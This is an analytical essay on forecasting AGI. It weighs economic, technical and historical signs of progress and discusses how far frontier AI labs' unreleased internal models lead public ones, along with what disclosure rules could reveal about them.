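Baumann's ten-year forecast runs until late 2028, so it could still come true. Whether it does may depend on how AGI is defined. He mainly used the usual definition, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that when GPT-6 Astra came out, an OpenAI leader declared that AGI had arrived. Baumann preferred a stricter definition, which requires machines to contribute at least half of the world economy. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, which is about 0.2% of world output. AI's contribution may be several times its price, but it is still far below half of the world economy.

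If AGI doesn't arrive by 2028, its absence will be only weak evidence that Baumann's 1.5% was a better estimate than the 10% he was criticizing. His estimate implied a 98.5% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive, and the other implied 90%, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1.09 in his favour. If AGI does arrive, the ratio will be almost 7 against him. The signs he named are therefore a better test of his reasoning than the final outcome, and they count against him.

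### Counting progress and counting projects

Baumann also cited an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked experienced researchers how far their own branch of AI had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5–10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take roughly another two to four centuries.

Hanson had asked only a dozen or so people, and they had to judge their distance from a goal nobody had reached. The result also depends heavily on assuming a constant rate of progress. A field that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years needs another 380 years at the same pace, but only about 22 if the distance covered doubles every five years. Hanson first published his estimate in 2012, the year of AlexNet, so the twenty years he asked about ended just as the field began to speed up.

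In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched publications, websites and other public sources for projects to build AGI, and found 45 in 30 countries. When McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey for the institute in 2020, they found 72 in 37 countries. The surveys did not measure progress, and some of the increase may come from better searching rather than new projects.

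These surveys show that by 2017 nobody could cite a lack of AGI projects as evidence that AGI was far off, since one researcher using public sources could find dozens. DeepMind and OpenAI were already among the largest. But a list of 45 projects gives little idea of which one will succeed, or whether any will. A project to simulate the human brain was also among the largest, and it has had much less influence on today's AI than either company.

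### What interest rates would show

Baumann thought financial markets were confidently dismissing early AGI, and he took this seriously because investors lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish turned this idea into a detailed argument about real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either way they lend less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. A standard formula is

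r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of their consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, g at 2% and no extinction risk, r is 3%. If consumption were going to grow by 30% a year, r would be 31%. Long-term real rates in rich countries were nowhere near that, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

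The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks early AGI is possible but unlikely. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI makes everyone ten times richer within ten years, and otherwise expect ordinary growth. The ten-year interest rate depends on the average value of a future dollar over both outcomes, and a dollar paid to people who are ten times richer adds very little to that average.

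| Chance of a tenfold rise in consumption within ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 8.8% |

A 10% chance adds less than one percentage point to interest rates, which is hard to detect when inflation, government borrowing and central banks also move them. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think AGI is likely to transform the economy within ten years, but weak evidence against the 10% forecast that Baumann was attacking.

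Investors may also be wrong. Someone who bets on higher interest rates could lose money for years before being proved right, and the winnings would be of little use if the person was by then already rich or dead. AI could even push rates down, because workers who fear losing their jobs save more.

In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2%, which gives no sign that investors expected an economic explosion. Wiblin estimated, however, that technology companies would spend perhaps $600 billion on AI in 2026, mainly on data centres and chips. The rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025, although old chips normally get cheaper. But Wiblin thought the spending could pay off without superintelligence if revenue kept growing for another couple of years. Investors are betting heavily on useful AI, which is consistent with Bouchard's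 report that financial analysts were not pricing in AGI.

### Brooks and the missing demonstration

Brooks uses a simpler test in his forecasts. If nobody has shown a technology working in a laboratory, he expects that customers won't be using it within the next few years. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions for self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, giving dates before which he thought certain things would not happen. For some predictions he gave separate dates for a demonstration and a product. He assessed the results in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

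| Technology | Earliest demonstration | Earliest product | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one | No demonstration |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that avoids repetitive patterns | 2023 | 2025 | Fluent, but without a lasting memory |

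The test has worked well for machines that have to operate in the physical world. In November 2022 Brooks read a forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion in 2025. He searched for a video of one carrying people on the kind of flight that would earn this money, and found none. Such flights earned nothing in 2025. His prediction about robots that help old people and his doubts about home deliveries have also held up.

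His record partly reflects how he phrased his predictions. Most say that something won't happen before a given date, so every delay counts in his favour, and predicting "not before 2100" for everything would have scored even better. When he also named a latest date, he was sometimes too optimistic. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused flights. Still, many of his dates contradicted confident claims by company executives, and he was usually more accurate than they were.

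Brooks predicted in 2018 that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He counts language models as a success, since the main paper behind them came out in June 2017 and ChatGPT made them famous around the start of 2023. This is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning. But he was right that the important paper already existed, and he admits that even as an expert he had no idea which one it was.

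The test also gives less warning for software than for robots, because a company can sell a program soon after it first works. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Wiblin recalls that two months later Karpathy tried some new ones and wrote that they were transforming his profession. Also in October 2025, Bouchard (2025) argued in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that agents did badly on practical tasks and would not improve rapidly, because they had no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from. By the following summer, agents had shown the practical ability that Bouchard found missing, and companies were using them for software work that would take a professional a full day.

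### What a visible boom should do to a forecast

Anyone who lowered their estimate of the chance that AGI is near because striking results were missing has to raise it when such results appear, because a person's present estimate is an average of the estimates they might hold after checking for those results. How far to raise it depends on how often AI booms, meaning runs of striking results that attract heavy investment, happen when AGI is still far away.

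Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years.

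A second boom came in the early 1980s with "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of them saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser found that this boom was mostly about useful commercial software, so its collapse is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts. He also found that some famous early predictions were less extreme in context, or may never have been made. Marvin Minsky, for example, denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

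Between 1956 and 2012, AI was in these booms roughly half the time, and AGI did not follow within ten years. That suggests about a 50% chance of seeing a boom when AGI is far off. The present boom is much larger, with products that earn tens of billions of dollars, so a boom like this one may be much rarer when AGI is far off. The table uses three values for that chance, with a starting probability of 20% that AGI is less than ten years away and a 90% chance of seeing a boom if AGI is that close.

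| Chance of such a boom if AGI is far off | Probability of AGI within ten years after seeing a boom | After seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 25% | 47% | 3% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

In the top row, the lack of a boom cuts the estimate to a quarter, while a boom raises it by only about half. A sceptic can therefore treat missing results as strong evidence and visible results as weak evidence, as with chess, without contradiction. But the sceptic can't consistently dismiss visible results entirely.

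Baumann's estimate of 1–2% already took account of the missing results. Suppose he had given them the weight in this table and now applied the same reasoning to the next ten years. He would remove the effect of seeing no boom and add the effect of seeing one, which would raise an estimate of 1.5% to 12%, 29% or 55%, depending on the row. These figures are only illustrative, but all of them are higher than the 10% chance of AGI within ten years that he once thought too high.

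### A boom in the wrong technology?

A sceptic can accept this calculation and still say, as Bouchard does, that the boom is in the wrong technology. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six abilities that AGI needs: planning tasks within tasks, learning continually, learning from video, learning from few examples, handling unfamiliar situations, and being reliable. In Bouchard's view, language models have made no progress on any of them. DeepMind's AlphaStar is an example of inefficient learning, since it studied 971,000 human games of StarCraft II and then practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top level.

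On this view, the missing sign is a successor to language models. Bouchard expects one eventually, but nobody knows what it will be or when someone will discover it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. But a commenter there pointed out that people who answer "unlikely" may still think the chance is above 10%.

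Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) replies that even if AGI needs a successor, it could come soon. The essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The transformer, the design behind language models, was nine years old in 2026. If we treat those nine years as the wait so far for the next advance of that size, the median remaining wait is nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. Deep learning was sixteen years old by the essay's count, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance of about five or less. The essay adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and companies already have the computers for that.

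The formula assumes that we are at a random moment in the wait, and it uses no information about AI. It also estimates only when the next advance of a given size will come, while AGI might need several advances, or one of a different kind. But it does show that needing another breakthrough is not by itself a reason to expect a long wait.

Astral Codex Ten also doubts that large language models need a successor yet. While larger models keep getting better, companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives. If the models stop improving, companies will try the many ideas researchers have already proposed. This weakens Bouchard's argument even if language models eventually stall, because a lack of promising successors is strong evidence only if people are looking hard for one, and the companies with the most computing power may not be.

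### The evidence in late 2026

AI agents have improved without the breakthroughs that sceptics thought they needed. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or other supposed obstacles before agents improved in late 2025, and credits the improvement to more data and computing power. As models made fewer mistakes at each step, they began to finish long tasks. Bouchard's six problems may therefore matter less for AGI than the list implies, or may matter only for work that AI still does badly.

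METR's measurements support the optimists. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that models were outgrowing its original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as one training method used up a larger share of computing power. METR's own update in November 2026 showed no slowdown yet. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

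Wiblin gives several reasons not to read too much into such figures. The tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, which are what AI does best. METR compares the models with people who have never seen the code before, while an employee who knew it well might finish in a fraction of the time. Success also varies between tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, at the level where models succeed half the time, they always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. An employer who wanted to replace a whole team would still need someone to do that last third.

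Messier work is harder to measure. Wiblin thinks the best attempts so far are some odd experiments: simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organize live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concluded in July 2026 that AI still struggles to run a business, and he counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

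Sceptics can still point out that no AI does a whole job without help. Brian, the commenter who proposed the Atari test, also suggested that only an AGI could do a company executive's job, with its planning and meetings. The AI managers' difficulties in running a business are good evidence that AI can't yet do every intellectual task a person can. They are much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2030, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

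## What outsiders can see of frontier AI research

Scores like these come mostly from models that companies have released or lent to testers. To judge how close the leading laboratories are to human-level AI, an outsider also has to ask what they have that nobody else has seen. The four kinds of sign now suggest different answers. Spending on AI is easy to see, and new models reach the public every few weeks, but companies explain much less about how they make them than they used to.

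### Fewer papers, and later ones

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarizes the report, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One current DeepMind scientist could not imagine the company releasing anything like Google's 2017 paper on the transformer today.

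A fixed embargo only slightly weakens the argument from silence, since an outsider can allow another six months for news to arrive. The vetting weakens it more, because a paper that fails is never published, and outsiders can't tell that it was ever written.

Outsiders can't count the papers that laboratories withhold, but they can check what companies disclose about the models they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall may come from the index's revised criteria and its addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI that year. Those changes don't affect a simpler comparison in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which reports that OpenAI,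 Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems.

Someone who only counted papers could miss the change, because the companies still publish many. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six universities had produced since 2020. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, and the companies' work in that area increasingly dealt with models before their release. In June 2026 The Information reported that frontier companies were cutting back the research they share, and that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, was urging academics to publish openly in response.

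DeepMind's publication rules may have led some staff to leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. Zeki's researchers think the rules weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions, but current and former staff also blamed low morale, a shift towards products, and rivals' offers of cash and shares. Of those who left in the latest year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which keep much of their own work private, so freedom to publish was probably not the main reason most of them left.

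### Models that only their makers use

An internal model is one that a laboratory uses itself and has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most capable AI systems to start as internal models, and some never to be released. The main reason is that AI researchers are AI companies' scarcest and most expensive workers. A company that automates some of their work can build its next model sooner and increase its lead over competitors. Selling access to the same model would give competitors the same help.

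Companies can also use a model internally in ways they wouldn't allow customers to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that can read a company's private code and start training runs. The public version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to what its makers can do with it, even when the internal version comes from the same training.

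Several people have estimated how far AI companies' internal models are ahead of public ones. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that what a well-connected outsider would learn from a job at a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer from AI company employees he asked was similar. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, count the days between the end of a model's training and its release. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses at the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time at the start of April 2026, putting it at a bit over an hour for the best public models and a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. The internal figure is less than double the public one, so at METR's latest doubling rate the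 lead would be under four months.

| Case | What the estimate measures | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | End of training to release | 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in 2024 | First known existence to release | At least 10 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos, 2026 | Assumed end of training to the release of its public relative, Claude Fable | Nearly 4 months |
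| Claude Mythos, 2026 | First internal use to published test results | About 1 month |
| Best models in April 2026 | Guessed difference in the length of tasks | Under 4 months |
| All private information at one company | Buck's overall guess | 2.5 months |

The two rows for Mythos show that outsiders can learn what a model can do before they can use it. This is one reason Buck's figure is lower than most of the others. Another is that an employee of one company doesn't see its competitors' secrets.

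Buck thinks competition has shortened the time between building a model and releasing it, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic between them have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the period that ended in 2024. But Buck expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls well ahead, because it would then have little need to release anything.

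Companies may also delay releasing a model because they or a government think it is dangerous. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it four months later. In the same period, the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

These estimates include only models that outsiders eventually heard about. If a company has used a model for a year without mentioning it, that model is missing from the table, so the true average could be longer. The same lead also matters more when progress is faster. A model four months ahead could do tasks about 1.5 times as long when time horizons doubled every seven months, and about 2.2 times as long with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

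### Results within days

Companies have announced some results from internal models quickly. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar awards. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the rest, using about 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. A week later, the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, was in the news.

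A proof is good advertising for an AI company because mathematicians can check it without knowing how the company trained its model. Outsiders therefore see some results within days, wait months for the model that produced them, and may never learn the training method.

But the short delays are known only for results that OpenAI chose to announce. A company has less reason to announce that its internal model is good at designing the next one. OpenAI also had rivals close behind it in mathematics. Axios reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems, and that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from them. Either way, rumours clearly reached competitors before the public heard anything.

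A striking result can also make an internal model look further ahead of public models than it is. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results on long-standing open problems that the company obtained with Astra before releasing it. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that two models already on sale then proved one of the ten, the existence of nonsofic groups, in an ordinary chat window. Those models had been able to prove it for some time before anyone asked them to.

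### Inputs that are hard to hide

The physical side of AI research is far more visible than the bomb project's was. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and is growing 3.3-fold a year, and that AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at its peak. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An unknown company that wanted to train a model as large as the leading ones would need chips from TSMC's supply or Huawei's much smaller one, and a site with enough power to run them. If nobody has noticed such a company, that is good evidence that none exists.

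Outsiders can also track hiring. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, and data on the main developers' staff, revenue and computing power. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and found that Anthropic's technical staff had been growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If a well-known group of specialists all moved to one company and stopped discussing their work publicly, people would notice within weeks.

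Outsiders can even use these figures to estimate the size of a model they haven't seen. *My picture of the present in AI* did this for Mythos before Anthropic announced it. One of the data centres Anthropic used had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in November 2025, enough for roughly 1.7 × 10²⁷ arithmetical operations a month. The calculation assumes that training took three months, used a third of the chips and ran at 30% efficiency:

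1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶

A commenter who started from the company's electricity supply and assumed 40% efficiency got 1.3 × 10²⁷. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is quite close for a model that neither person had used. But they measure only the amount of computing used. A better algorithm could produce a much more capable model with the same amount of computing, and that improvement would not be visible in satellite photographs.

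Financial disclosures reveal a little more about what happens inside a company. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to tell investors about its business. In an October filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code in September, according to Infobae. In a November filing, it listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Such filings are more trustworthy than ordinary announcements because false statements in them can lead to lawsuits and fines.

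The figure most relevant to timelines comes from a September post in which Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders could not have worked this out from chips or job advertisements, and they can't easily check it because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company was also about to ask investors for money when it published the estimate.

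Outsiders can therefore use inputs to identify who is developing frontier AI and roughly how large their models are. Inputs are much less useful for judging whether a known laboratory is one year or ten years from human-level AI, because it would probably be buying as many chips as it could in either case.

### How long a method stays exclusive

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a company's advantage lasts. When one matches the best closed model from some months earlier, its makers must have learned how to get the same performance.

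Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical samples. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, which explains the method, gives a lag of six months if the open model's central score has to be higher. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6–7 months in cyber-security in October 2026.

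Private benchmarks are probably a better guide than public ones, because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models needed 8.5 months to match o1 but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the model they use to mark the start of reliable AI agents. They also report that an open model, Kimi K3, may beat Claude Fable on their own set of tests, though they still prefer Fable for daily work.

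The lag between closed and open models could understate or overstate how long methods stay secret. Developers of open models often train them on the answers of closed ones, a technique called distillation. This lets them copy an ability without discovering how the other company produced it, so Buck thinks the lag understates how far behind their algorithms are. But they usually have fewer chips, so they may know how a closed model works long before they can build one like it. An open model can also match a closed one using different methods.

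Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to ten months, counted from the day the closed model goes on sale. Companies have their models internally for about four months before that, so 8–14 months pass between the end of a model's training and the day anyone can download something as good. By comparison, GCHQ was up to six years ahead of open research on public-key cryptography. If AI companies' leads are closer to one year, someone who judges the field by what is freely available will think it is about a year less advanced than it is.

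### Does the silence mean a breakthrough?

Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from missing papers, but DeepMind's embargo is weaker evidence of a secret breakthrough. American physicists in 1940 had little reason to stop publishing unless they thought a bomb was possible. AI companies would have a reason to publish less even if none of them expected human-level AI for decades, because their competitors earn billions of dollars from similar products. DeepMind tightened its rules after investors had begun to worry that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. It also holds back papers that make Gemini look bad, which would do little to hide a breakthrough.

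The transparency scores fit this explanation. Meta's and Mistral's scores both fell a long way, though neither company was leading the field in 2025. If companies had gone quiet because they had found something extraordinary, scores should have fallen most at the companies with the best models. This evidence is only indirect, because the index measures what companies say about their products rather than what research they publish.

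The table gives illustrative figures for a company that has a 10% chance of having made a major unpublished breakthrough.

| What outsiders see | Chance if there is a breakthrough | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breakthrough afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes fewer papers of every kind | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| It stops publishing on one subject and continues on the rest | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
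| It stops releasing models but keeps buying more chips | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

The first row is closest to what has happened, and it hardly changes the estimate. The third row describes what Buck expects from a company that is confidently ahead. But the delays to Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 have also made this sign less informative, because a company may now stop releasing models for safety or legal reasons. If that raises the 5% to 15%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the final probability to 18%.

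When laboratories published most of what they found, the absence of important new methods from a year's papers suggested that nobody had found any. Laboratories now publish less, so that inference is weak for training methods, though it still works fairly well for abilities that a company would want to show off.

### Disclosures that would help

Governments have begun to require some information about internal models. Kwon and Casper compared three laws and a bill as they stood in January 2026 and found gaps in all four.

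| Rule | What it requires for internal models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | General policy documents | Companies owe detailed assessments only when they release a system, and the exemption for research has no clear boundary |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | Nobody independently checks them, and the law doesn't define how "extensively" a company must use a model before duties apply |
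| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, and registration of developers | Registration tells officials who the developers are, but not what internal systems they have |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Code, data and models when officials ask | Officials can enforce it only after a release, and must already know whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with medicine, where a drug company must show regulators its plans and results before and during human trials. That requirement is much of the reason a lack of visible research is informative about life extension. For AI, most duties begin when a product goes on sale, which may be months after the company started using it for research. AI Futures Notes argues that such rules can make matters worse by delaying the public release while internal use continues.

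*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or the production of training data, whether or not customers can use them too. A company would report how these models score on tests of AI research and programming, how they differ from public models, what share of its internal computing they use, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would release the test scores with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever was sooner.

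Silence would become informative again if companies had to publish results on a fixed timetable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some company has an internal model more than a year ahead of anything public. Under present rules, outsiders might have a 70% chance of hearing nothing if such a model exists, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability that it exists only from 20% to about 16%. If companies had to publish their best internal scores every 90 days, and independent testers checked them, the chance of hearing nothing about an existing model might fall from 70% to 10%. A quarter with no unusual scores would then lower the probability that such a model exists from 20% to about 3%.

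The most useful disclosures for judging how close a company is to human-level AI are its models' test scores, the date it first used each model, and the share of its research that AI does without close supervision. Safety policies and lists of prohibited uses matter for other reasons, but they would look much the same at a company one year from human-level AI as at one twenty years away. Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that the best models may be close to the maximum score on some current tests, and a model that already scores 98% can improve enormously with little change in its score.

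Companies have reasonable objections to disclosure. If competitors learned of a sudden shift of computing power to internal use, they would infer that something important was happening and might hurry. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or to auditors who agree to keep it confidential. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share test results with selected officials before they start using a model internally. These compromises would help governments more than the public. People who can't see the reports could reason only that officials would probably have reacted to an alarming one, which adds a step to the argument.

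Voluntary figures could also help if companies published them regularly. Anthropic has estimated Claude's share of its research for February and August 2026, but both figures appeared in one post, which doesn't yet give outsiders reason to expect regular updates. If it published a new estimate every quarter for several years and then stopped without explanation, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the number had become sensitive.
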